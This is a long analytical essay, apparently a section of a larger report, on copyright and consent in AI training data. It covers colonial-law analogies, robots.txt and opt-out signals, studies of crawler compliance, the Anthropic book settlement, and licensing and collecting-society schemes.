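The US Department of Justice says that the public benefits of training far outweigh the harm to authors. Chief Justice Marshall described a similar argument in 1823, when he remarked that Europe's rulers had easily convinced themselves that civilisation and Christianity were ample compensation for the countries they took. Several scholars think technology companies resemble the colonial powers in other ways too, and two of them insist that they mean the comparison literally.

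### Who draws the comparison

In *Making data colonialism liveable*, the media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2019) write that they use the word colonialism "not as a metaphor". They are referring to its economic function. They argue that colonial powers took resources, came to treat the taking as normal, and so funded industrial capitalism, and that companies now do the same with daily life by recording what people do on their phones, at work and in shops. They accept that the methods, scale and intensity have changed.

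Couldry and Mejias base their legal argument on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who defended colonialism and, for a time, the Nazis. Schmitt thought that Europeans had taken the Americas without the authority of any existing law, and that the seizure created a new legal order. He also thought that Europeans' superior knowledge, which they showed by mapping the land, gave them title through "effective occupation". Couldry and Mejias think that data companies work the same way. The companies collect first, lawmakers then argue about details without questioning the collection, and the companies claim that only their computers can turn the data into higher knowledge. On this view, it hardly matters whether users clicked "accept", and paying them would only make the collection look respectable.

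They wrote this three years before ChatGPT. In Truthout's *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*, they extend the argument to generative AI, and worry less about famous novelists than about ordinary people's emails, photos and videos. They also equate Britain's treatment of Australia as terra nullius with the doctrine of discovery, but these were different rules, since discovery left the inhabitants a right to occupy their land.

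The law professor Julie Cohen (2018) argues in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* that companies treat personal information as a public domain, a stock of raw material free for the taking, although no law makes it so. This assumes that the material is abundant and that nobody has a prior claim to it, as Locke assumed when he wrote that "in the beginning all the World was America". These assumptions conflict with privacy law, but engineers acted first. In 1994 a Netscape programmer devised the cookie, which lets a website recognise a returning visitor, and advertisers had adopted it widely before an internet standards body could agree on privacy limits. Companies then used secrecy and contracts to keep rivals from taking the data they had collected.

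Cohen wrote about tracking, but her argument applies even better to training. When developers call a page "publicly available", they imply that being able to access it means they have permission to use it. The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries that don't name the sites the companies crawled are a fair example of her point about secrecy.

Shoshana Zuboff (2019) argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that the closest precedent is the Requerimiento, the speech that conquistadors read out before attacking. She calls this "conquest by declaration", drawing on the philosopher John Searle's idea that people can make something true by declaring it true. When a waiter serves two friends identical bowls of soup, for example, each bowl belongs to the friend it was placed in front of, as long as both accept this. Zuboff thinks Google made six such declarations, starting with "We claim human experience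 as raw material free for the taking". The others claim rights to turn that experience into data, to own the data, to know what they reveal, to decide how to use them, and to control the conditions that protect all these rights. Mustafa Suleyman's remark that open web pages are "freeware" fits her theory. The remark could become true only if publishers and judges accepted it, and many publishers have sued instead.

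*How Colonial Law Shaped Modern Data Extraction*, from Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery, is a podcast recording of a talk by Jordan Loewen-Colón, a scholar of Taíno and Mennonite descent. The capital letters in OpenAI's terms of service reminded him of the Requerimiento. He separates the claim that colonial property law shaped today's data law from the claim that the two share a way of reasoning. The first claim is hard to show for fair use. Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the founding American opinion on fair use in 1841, had joined Marshall's 1823 opinion on Indian land, but he took fair use from English cases about abridged books. The comparison therefore has to rest on the shared way of reasoning.

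Clear (2024), a computing teacher in Auckland, suggests in *Large Language Models, the 'Doctrine of Discovery' and 'Terra Nullius' Declared Again?* that datasets and scraped web pages are "today's new 'terra nullius'". He borrows a list of the classic ways to acquire territory: occupation, conquest, cession, accretion and prescription. A state could occupy only terra nullius, land without an owner, and needed a war or a treaty to take land that had one. A licensing deal is a kind of cession. Prescription gives title to whoever has held a place openly and without challenge for a long time. It is the closest parallel to Suleyman's "social contract", but Clear leaves it aside. He also notes that New Zealand automatically protects a work for its author's life plus 50 years, which makes protected works hard to describe as ownerless.

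In *The Caribbean is Becoming a Digital Plantation for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiola Inniss (2026) makes the most specific case for the comparison. She says that Europeans claimed the Caribbean in 1493 as nobody's land, and that developers now treat its culture as "data nullius", or nobody's data. The history is wrong, since the pope described the inhabitants that year and still gave their countries away, but her legal argument doesn't depend on it. In a paper on the same theme, Inniss contrasts American fair use with fair dealing, a narrower rule that Caribbean countries inherited from Britain and that covers only listed purposes such as research and criticism. An American company can therefore plead fair use when it trains on a Jamaican newspaper, while a Jamaican start-up that trains at home on an American newspaper has a much weaker defence. Americans then sell the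 product back to Jamaicans, which is why she calls the arrangement a plantation.

Inniss would allow data mining. She recommends the EU's 2019 directive as a model for the region, so she evidently thinks a copyright exception with an opt-out can respect ownership.

### The four tests side by side

| Test | Colonial grounds | Fair use | Mining exceptions | Implied consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it free to take? | "Practically unoccupied" and "waste" land: no owner. Discovery: owners with limited rights | Works have owners, who cannot forbid fair copying | Works have owners, who can forbid mining only in some countries | Works have owners, who are said to have given a licence |
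| Who authorised it? | A pope, or the states that gained | A judge, after the copying | A legislature, before it | The developer |
| Did the holders agree? | Requerimiento: under threat. Waitangi: to a different text | Their agreement is irrelevant | EU: silence counts as permission, except for research. Japan and Singapore: no say | Developers infer it from silence |
| What did they get? | Missionaries, English law, some payment | No payment; a product they may use | No payment; a product they may use | Search traffic, but not from training |

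Marshall's rule is a better precedent than terra nullius, because nobody who defends fair use argues that a newspaper article has no owner. Under it, the Piankeshaw could stay on their land but could not choose who bought it. Similarly, if training is fair use, an author can still sell copies of her book but can't sell or withhold permission to train on it. A large difference is that Congress created copyright and limited it in the same statute, whereas the Piankeshaw held their land before Congress existed.

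Terra nullius does fit the Hungarian fishermen's song. Copyright law does not recognise the villagers' claim, just as the English law that settlers brought to New South Wales did not recognise Aboriginal ownership. In both cases the newcomers' law decided what counted as ownership. Copyright law also does not recognise claims to much of what Inniss wants to protect, such as dialects and shared musical traditions. The situation Sill (2026) describes in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* is closer to Marshall's rule, because American law recognises tribes as sovereign but leaves agencies and technology companies in practical control of tribal data.

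Locke would probably have sided with the writers, because a page, like a ploughed field, is the product of someone's labour. Developers can borrow his other argument, that most of a thing's value comes from the labour done on it, because a single page is worth almost nothing to them until they have trained a model on billions of pages. But Locke applied that argument to land he thought nobody owned, and he never said that a man could take his neighbour's field because he would farm it better.

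Copyright exceptions differ greatly from colonial justifications in who has the authority to permit the taking. Judge Stein gains nothing if OpenAI wins, while the Spanish crown gained a great deal from Alexander VI's grant of lands in the Americas. For a German novelist, the EU's text and data mining exception is more like an Enclosure Act. The parliament that passed such acts had real power over the village but heard mostly from people with property. Implied consent comes closest to the colonial pattern, because the developer who wants a page also decides whether its publisher agreed to its use.

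The Requerimiento and the Treaty of Waitangi each resemble a different part of the argument that publishers consented to training. The Spanish notary recorded that the listeners had been given a chance to submit, and a developer's lawyer can likewise point to a robots.txt file that did not block crawlers. But a site that blocks crawlers faces no war, and in Europe its refusal has legal force. Waitangi is the better parallel because each side relied on a different text. Similarly, publishers let crawlers in so that readers could find them through search, while developers took this as permission to train. Unlike the Māori chiefs, however, the publishers signed nothing.

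### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonial powers killed, enslaved and expelled people, and nothing in the training of AI models compares with that. Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, writes that "We are the native peoples now", but her readers have not been driven from their homes. Loewen-Colón imagined himself bound among his Taíno ancestors while a priest read out the terms of their subjugation, and wondered whether today's terms were "perhaps equally violent". But someone who declines OpenAI's terms only has to find another chatbot. Couldry and Mejias can call data collection literally colonialism only because they define colonialism mainly by what it did for capitalism. They also say that subjection was central to colonialism, but the subjection they see today is constant tracking, which is very different from rule by a foreign army.

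Copying also leaves the original in place. A hunting ground that a settler ploughs can no longer feed the Mohegans, whereas many developers can train on the same article and people can still read it. Authors answer that they lose markets, which is a good answer when a chatbot gives readers the day's news. Monsanto's case also shows that a company can lose property in its files while still holding them. But a translator loses most of her work to the technology itself, and the lack of permission deprives her only of a fee and the chance to refuse. If she was entitled to them, she has suffered a real wrong, though a much smaller one than the loss of a homeland.

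Authors can also sue, and some have won or settled. Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, Thomson Reuters beat ROSS, and German songwriters beat OpenAI. By contrast, no Indian nation was a party to the case in which Marshall limited the rights of all of them. Still, access to a court doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. The Mohegans argued their claim before royal commissions, and the Oneida lost in 2005 partly because so much time had passed.

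Going to court is also expensive. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that Getty Images, worth over $4.8 billion in 2021, could sue Stability AI over 12 million photographs, while an average American could not afford to sue. The essay expressed hope that Getty's case would also protect ordinary people by making developers more careful. In London, however, Getty could not prove that the training had taken place in Britain. Class actions help, because a few authors can sue on behalf of many. A Jamaican novelist, unlike an American one, can even sue in America without registering her book there. But unless she registered it in time, she can't claim statutory damages or her lawyers' fees, and must prove what the copying cost her, which may be a few dollars.

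Elected legislatures passed the mining exceptions, and some gave authors a way to refuse. The strongest reply is that people outside those countries had no vote, as Inniss says of the Caribbean. Even they have more protection than the Piankeshaw had. Under the Berne Convention, which Jamaica's own government joined, the United States must give a Jamaican novelist the same copyright as an American one. But enforcement is weak. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators ruled that it could suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. The United States still did not open its market. A small country with a good claim about AI training could expect a similar result.

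### What a shared pattern of reasoning proves

Even if an argument for training exactly matched a colonial one, that would not show that training is wrong, because people can use a good argument to defend a bad cause. Railways also rely on public benefit to justify buying a farmer's field against his will, and every government taxes people who never agreed to pay.

But the colonial record is a good reason to distrust certain arguments when the taker makes them. Intelligent men believed that the land was empty, that its people had not objected, or that they were better off. All of this was false, and the believers or their friends stood to gain. So it counts for little that a developer's own lawyers find such arguments convincing. Someone without a stake has to check the facts for each kind of material, since they may differ. Nobody owns the facts in the dolphin story, but thousands of sites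 have objected by blocking AI crawlers. Nobody has measured how much the public gains from unlicensed training.

The comparison also helps in choosing what to check. Copyright lawyers ask whether a use is transformative, but they seldom ask whether the people affected had a say in the rule, or whether the law has any category for what they have lost. People who have read about Waitangi or New South Wales are more likely to ask both questions.

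### The second enclosure

The legal scholar James Boyle uses the history of land to warn against more property rights. *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (Boyle, 2003) compares the growth of intellectual property, including patents on parts of the human genome, with the fencing of the English commons. Boyle says the law used to put "a thin layer of intellectual property rights around a commons of material", which later creators could draw on, but legislators then came to assume that more rights were always better.

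Boyle thinks fencing ideas is harder to defend than fencing fields. Villagers could ruin a pasture by grazing too many animals on it, which gave landowners at least an argument for enclosure, but nobody can wear out a poem by reading it. New works also contain pieces of old ones, so every new intellectual property right makes the next work more expensive to produce.

On this view, a publisher who demands a fee each time a machine analyses a text is like a squire who used an Enclosure Act to fence off common land. A general right over training could also restrict biologists who mine scientific papers, and their universities could not afford the licences that the largest AI companies could.

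This objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Copyright in the wording of an article is much older than language models, so a publisher that enforces it against copying encloses nothing new. The theory of market dilution comes closer to enclosure, because it would let authors use copyright against competition itself. A right over an artist's style would go further, because copyright has never protected style.

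Boyle's argument also gives AI companies only limited support. Cohen points out that a commons has rules about sharing and care, while anyone may take from a public domain and keep the results. Wikipedia's licence makes it a commons in her sense. A developer that trains on the open web and then keeps its model, data and list of sources secret is taking from a commons as if it were a public domain. Boyle's argument best supports developers who give something back, such as the National Library of Norway, whose models anyone may use.

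### When developers are the ones copied

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A week earlier, the US Department of Justice had told Judge Stein that training is fair use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) explains that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, and American developers defend training on the web in the same way.

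The Americans' best reply is that distillers break a promise. To use ChatGPT at scale, an engineer has to open an account and accept OpenAI's terms, while a crawler's operator can collect public pages without agreeing to anything. That is a real legal difference, and it lets OpenAI defend scraping and object to distillation in court without contradicting itself. It is weaker as a moral argument. OpenAI can make every customer accept its terms because it controls access to ChatGPT. The mother who posted on a forum about her premature baby had no way to make a crawler's operator agree to anything, and developers have often ignored the terms of sites that forbid scraping.

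Developers can also correctly argue that a distilled chatbot competes with the original, and the New York Times makes the same argument about ChatGPT. National security is a separate issue because it concerns who gets the technology, not whether copying wrongs the person who wrote the text.

OpenAI doesn't claim to own ChatGPT's answers, because its terms assign whatever rights it has in them to the user. Answers that users post on open websites become public data like anything else there, and a Chinese company that scrapes them hasn't agreed to any terms. A developer that defends crawling has to accept this. American developers who train on recent web crawls also train on chatbot answers, because those crawls contain a lot of them.

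The developers' complaint about distillation weakens one defence of training. A company that distils ChatGPT leaves OpenAI's model untouched on OpenAI's servers, yet OpenAI still thinks it has lost something. OpenAI can't consistently tell a newspaper that training took nothing because the articles are still on the newspaper's website. The inconsistency doesn't show which of the developers' positions is wrong, since they might be right about training on the web and wrong about distillation.

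## Could creators be asked for consent, and would refusal work?

People who publish on the open web can't make a crawler's operator accept their terms the way OpenAI can make its customers accept its own. Whether a developer needs their agreement therefore depends on whether the law presumes that someone who says nothing has agreed.

### Who pays for silence

An opt-in rule lets a developer use a work only if the rightholder has agreed, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the rightholder has refused. Some laws give the rightholder no choice, including those of Japan and Singapore, and American law wherever training is fair use.

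Suppose a photographer has put 5,000 pictures on her own website. Magazines, clients and fans have copied 3,000 of them to about 300 other sites.

| Rule | Pictures a developer may take if she does nothing | If she refuses on her own site | Who pays for her silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | 5,000 | 5,000, though some developers may respect her wishes | She does |
| Opt-out | 5,000 | 3,000, from the other sites | She does |
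| Opt-in | None | None | The developer does |

In the middle row, a refusal covers only the site where she posts it, which is how the usual method works. To protect the other 3,000 pictures, she would have to persuade 300 site owners to refuse too.

Under an opt-in, the developer has to find the photographer. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. Each entry gives the address of the image file, not the page where the picture appeared, and the file often sits on a hosting company's server that reveals little about the owner. The researchers looked for copyright notices in the captions, pictures and file data of 47.7 million English entries and found them in about 2.5 per cent. If her pictures were typical, a developer would find notices on about 130 of the 5,000.

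OpenAI and Anthropic each report training on more than a billion images. Tracing the owners of a billion images at one minute each would take more than 8,000 working years. One message could cover all 5,000 of the photographer's pictures, but only if the developer knew they were hers.

### How a site refuses

The usual method is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website. The photographer's might look like this:

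```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler, and the lines below it apply to that crawler. The slash stands for the whole site, so Google's search crawler may fetch everything. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl. She asks both to fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler she hasn't named, and she asks these to stay out of her clients' folder. But a named crawler follows only its own group of lines, so this file lets Googlebot into the clients' folder. She would have to repeat the last line in Googlebot's group to keep that crawler out.

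A robots.txt file applies only to a site's own addresses, so it does not protect copies of a work hosted elsewhere. It also relies on crawler operators choosing to comply, since the technical standard states that its rules do not control access. The rules identify crawlers by name, and site owners often get the names wrong. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5 per cent of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

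Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Once they learned about it, many wanted to use it, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it.

There are other ways to refuse:

- *Terms of use* can forbid training in plain language, but most crawlers don't heed them.
- *Tags* in a page's code can say "noai". Liu and colleagues found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.
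- *Registries* attach the refusal to the work instead of the site. Spawning, a start-up that artists helped to found, built one for images, and Stability AI agreed in 2022 to respect it. A registry can cover copies on other sites, provided that the developer checks it and can recognise a cropped or resized picture.
- *Blocking* by a company such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, turns crawlers away instead of asking them to leave. It can't separate Google's training from Google's search, because one crawler collects pages for both.

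### The newer signals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a better signal for nearly two years in a group called AIPREF. In October 2025 the group's chairs reported in their IETF slides that its last call, the final round of comments on a draft, had failed. An August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, AI training and search, and a site could allow one and refuse the other. A September version has three, according to Hidaka (2026) on a Japanese marketing firm's blog. The August draft does not oblige anyone to follow a stated preference. It also does not specify what a developer should assume when a site has stated no preference, which leaves the choice between opt-in and opt-out to the law.

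In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI moved ahead of the group by announcing that they would honour a single training opt-out. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* explains that a site writes an ordinary robots.txt entry with a purpose where the crawler's name would go. A publisher can refuse all four companies with one entry. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* and promises to implement it "in the coming months".

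The signal is still one engineer's proposal, and Alissa Cooper (2026) complains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the announcements didn't explain how it relates to the IETF's unfinished work. Southern (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* that the companies will also apply it differently. At Google, it will also cover grounding, the use of pages to answer a Gemini user's question, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an opt-out on 1 March 2027. Site owners who refused through those tags and miss the news will then allow training by default.

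Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies launched in September 2025, lets a site add a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which can include a fee. At launch, no major AI developer had promised to follow it. The signal the four companies have adopted lets a site refuse but not set a price. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes another file, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

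### Who has refused

Longpre and colleagues sampled about 14,000 of the websites behind three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, choosing nearly 4,000 of the largest and 10,000 at random. They read archived monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. Sites that completely blocked at least one AI-related crawler held about 1 per cent of the text in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among large news sites it reached nearly 45 per cent. Terms of use restricted far more of the text, about 45 per cent in C4.

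These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks even one organisation. On the largest C4 sites, owners had blocked OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of the text, Anthropic from 13.3 per cent, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 per cent and Meta from 4.1 per cent.

Later surveys suggest that refusal has stayed concentrated among popular sites. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) reports that almost 21 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7 per cent of 11,100 popular landing pages disallowed AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 per cent disallowed all bots. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026 and found that 18 blocked a training crawler and 467 mentioned no AI crawler.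 These sites are no guide to what artists want, because start-ups want people to find them and Mehri's company sells help with appearing in chatbots' answers.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. A developer that obeyed every refusal and added no other data would therefore train on news with a higher proportion of misinformation.

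### Do crawlers comply?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test on a busy university website. The researchers made the site's robots.txt stricter every two weeks and recorded what each crawler fetched. The table gives the share of requests that complied with the two strictest versions.

| Crawler | Operator and purpose | One folder allowed | Nothing allowed |
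|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | 0% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching pages for users | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, search | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple, search | 44% | 4% |

This was one site, and some crawlers visited it only a few hundred times. Low scores may also have innocent causes. Other programs can use a crawler's name, and fewer than 40 per cent of AI search crawlers and assistants rechecked robots.txt within a week, so some may have used an old copy. Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own sites and found that Applebot did comply. Their results for GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider match Kim's.

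Crawlers that fetch pages to answer a question seem to obey robots.txt less reliably. Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, caught ChatGPT-User opening forbidden pages on their own server, although it had complied fully with Kim's total ban. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity getting round a block with crawlers that did not identify themselves. TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge bots, reported that 13.26 per cent of AI requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025 (*State of the AI Bots*, 2025). According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit also reported that roughly 15 per cent of page-fetching agents in Europe reached forbidden addresses in the first half of 2026. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, but the independent tests also found these bots ignoring restrictions.

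So if the photographer blocks OpenAI and Anthropic completely, their training crawlers will probably stay off her site, but the 300 other sites are a larger problem for her.

### What a refusal can't undo

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period that starts around March 2013, but OpenAI did not publish the name GPTBot until August 2023. For the first ten years of that period, no site could have refused OpenAI's training crawler by name.

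Other people hold copies too. Cui and colleagues found that FineWeb, which draws on Common Crawl, contains text from sites that forbid AI training. Deleting a page doesn't help, because the archive holds a copy of the text. Deleting a picture helps more, because CommonPool contains only the pictures' web addresses, and anyone who downloads the collection later has to fetch each picture again. Nearly a quarter of the links in one part of it no longer worked. But by July 2025 people had already downloaded CommonPool more than two million times.

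Cui and colleagues also tested 2,622 sentences from websites and found that commercial models had memorised 382 of them, some from local newspapers that block AI crawlers. They count this as a breach of robots.txt, and it may be, but the models could have learned the sentences before the newspapers blocked the crawlers, or from other sites that carried the same stories.

Removing a work from a finished model is harder still, because training spreads its influence over billions of weights. Retraining the model without the work is certain to remove it, but no developer will do that for one photographer. Faster methods adjust the weights until the model stops producing the material. Microsoft researchers tried this in 2023 to remove the Harry Potter books from a model, but others later extracted knowledge of the books from it.

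When a developer trains a new model, it can delete previously copied pages from sites that have since opted out. The Swiss institutions behind the open model Apertus did so in 2025. This doesn't change existing models, but companies replace those within a year or two, and the developer has to do little more than check a list of sites.

### Refusing without bargaining power

In his opinion on the dolphin case, Advocate General Szpunar assumes that a publisher that can say no can also ask for something in return. Schrepel objects that blocking Google hurts a publisher far more than it hurts a chatbot. The objection rests on the economic idea of an outside option, which is what each side can do if the deal fails. Szpunar never compares the two sides' options. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined the market between publishers and Google since 2020, that none has found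 that publishers can bargain, and that Szpunar cites none of them. Szpunar also omits the European Commission's investigation of the same conduct, which had opened eleven months before his opinion.

The criticism applies most directly to chatbots that retrieve news. A site can refuse training by GPTBot without leaving any search engine. But Google plans to make the shared signal cover both training and grounding, so a newspaper that refuses one would again give up the other.

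In training, the photographer is in a weak position for a different reason. No developer would miss her 5,000 pictures from a dataset of a billion. An enforceable refusal would let her keep her work out of a model, which may be all she wants, but it would not get her paid unless many photographers refused together.

### The case against asking first

California's bill AB 412 would make AI developers identify and disclose the registered copyrighted works they train on. It does not require permission, but developers would have to identify the works before they could ask the owners for it. In June 2026, while the bill was before the state Senate, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt that nobody could comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and software companies can register code without showing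 it to the public. A poem on a forum may carry no sign of who owns it or whether it is registered.

These are good objections to AB 412, but they apply less to an opt-in, because a developer wouldn't have to find out what is registered. It could leave out everything it has no licence for, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they trained their small models on open text.

Mullin also argues that such rules favour the largest companies. The bill covers anyone who offers a generative model to Californians, including hobbyists who adapt someone else's model and, unlike Google, cannot afford a compliance department. Legislators could exempt small developers, as they have already exempted universities and government bodies, but that would not help a start-up that wants to compete with Google at full scale and has to buy the same licences.

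Orphan works, whose owners nobody can trace, are the hardest case for an opt-in, because a work can't be used without a reply even if the only person who could consent has died or lost access to the account. Since 2012, EU law has let libraries use orphan works after a diligent search, but searching for the author of a forum post would cost far more than the post is worth to a developer. An opt-in would in effect ban the use of most old forums and personal blogs. Kandpal's models did worse on everyday situations, and this is the kind of writing they seemed to lack.

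An opt-in therefore looks practical mainly for publishers, picture agencies and record labels, which already sell licences. For anonymous writing, an opt-out that covered old copies and every developer would protect people who object without banning the use of everyone else's writing, though it would not help people who never learn they can object.

### What the public says

In a November 2026 poll, 78 per cent of Australians wanted to keep the law that makes AI companies ask permission to use creative work, and 9 per cent wanted to drop the requirement (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*). The firm RedBridge surveyed 1,524 adults online, and the Australian Recording Industry Association, which represents record labels, released the results. Even among the third who supported training AI models in Australia, 71 per cent would keep the requirement. Asked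 about a company that cited national security, 78 per cent said it should still need permission.

ARIA has an obvious interest, since its members sell the licences the law requires. It released the poll a week after the leaders of a parliamentary committee said the copyright law wasn't working. None of the questions Laguilles describes mentioned a drawback, such as a weaker or more expensive chatbot, and people tend to favour requiring permission when they aren't told of any drawbacks. But a national margin of more than eight to one is too wide to be due to the wording alone, and support for the requirement was at least 65 per cent in every age, gender, income and education group.

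## Who would be paid for training data, and how much?

The Australians in that poll wanted AI companies to ask before using creative work. Governments have shown more interest in making the companies pay, and India and Australia have both considered schemes in which payment would largely replace permission. So far, though, the money has come from one large lawsuit and private deals, mostly with big publishers.

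### The Anthropic settlement

On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the authors and publishers whose books it had pirated. It is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so Anthropic faced a trial only over its pirated copies. American law lets the owner of a registered book claim damages without proving any loss, normally between $750 and $150,000 for each work. With 482,460 books in the settlement, a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion.

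The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, which is four times the legal minimum according to Judge Martínez-Olguín's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Of the total, $122 million goes to lawyers, expenses and administration. Rightholders had claimed 440,490 of the books by April, so the novelist Courtney Milan calculates in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that each claimed book brings in $3,127. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author and the publisher normally get half each. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, can expect about $21 million.

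A book qualified for payment only if it had a standard book number and a US Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. Foreign publishers often don't register, and the judge refused when two Italian publishers and others asked her to widen the list. One American author complained that her publisher had never registered three of her books, which cost her $4,500. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* estimates that about 7 per cent of the seven million pirated works qualified. Some of the seven million were probably duplicates, so the true share may be higher.

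The settlement's $3,000 per book pays for piracy, not for training. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought every book covered for less than $10 million, and under Alsup's ruling it could then have lawfully scanned and trained on them. The settlement covers copying before 25 August 2025 but doesn't grant a licence, and authors remain free to sue over what Claude writes. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

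Authors may have to wait for the money because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. In August, three law firms filed two appeals over fees, and an author who objects to the registration rule filed another that could delay payment.

### Private deals and paid crawling

A few publishers have sold licences without going to court. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to an opinion article in Startup Daily. Reddit told investors the same year that its data licences were worth $203 million over two to three years. HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book, half of a $5,000 fee, to let a technology company train on it for three years, and each author could refuse. The HarperCollins fee is the best guide to what a developer would pay for a book if it had to ask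 permission, and it is of the same order of magnitude as the payment per book in the Anthropic settlement.

IT Brief Australia lists other agreements, including Google's with the news agency AAP and one between the music generator Udio and Merlin, which licenses recordings for independent labels. Many such deals pay partly or wholly for showing articles in a chatbot's answers, so their totals overstate the price of training data.

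Developers mostly sign licensing deals with companies that own large archives or could afford to sue. The law firm Ashurst sees licences for "high-value" books, news and music emerging in Australia, which has no copyright exception for text and data mining. But APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for Australian songwriters, complains that no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years. A developer has little reason to ask while it can train in Virginia, where Australian copyright law doesn't apply.

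Paid crawling could bring in smaller sites. Cloudflare began testing a version in July 2025:

1. The site's owner sets a price per page.
2. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the web's old code for "payment required" and the price.
3. The crawler's operator, which has registered and given payment details, accepts the price or goes without the page.
4. Cloudflare sends the page, bills the operator and passes the money on.

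If every site had charged one cent a page, Common Crawl's June 2026 archive of 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts would have cost $21 million to collect. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, and the average host would have earned 51 cents. Developers can also avoid paying for any page already in Common Crawl, which is free to download.

The money also goes to whoever controls the site. Reddit kept the fees from licensing its users' posts. The mother who wrote about her premature daughter would get nothing if her forum charged companies to crawl it.

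### Licensing through a collecting society

A developer can negotiate with a society that represents thousands of songwriters instead of with each one. The Copyright Agency, which collects fees for Australian writers and publishers, distinguishes two forms of licence in its *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025). Rightholders authorise the society to include their work in a voluntary collective licence, but they can't refuse a statutory one. An extended collective licence falls between these. The society negotiates for its members, and the law extends the deal to non-members in the same field unless they withdraw. Norway's National Library uses this kind of licence to show books still in copyright to readers in Norway.

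Suppose 6,000 of a country's 10,000 illustrators belong to a collecting society. A developer signs one contract with the society and may train on the work of all 10,000. The society sets money aside for the 4,000 outsiders, and its staff then have to find them. In the EU, a society may treat money as undistributable after about three years if it can't trace the owner, and that money often goes to the members. The members therefore have a reason not to want a thorough search, so regulators have to watch for lax ones.

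The collecting societies have the advantage of existing records and payment systems. Screenrights (2025), an Australian society for film and television, made A$43.5 million available to its members in 2024/25, mostly from existing statutory licences. But these records cover people who publish professionally. EU law allows a society to bind non-members only if it is sufficiently representative of the field, and nobody represents people who write forum posts.

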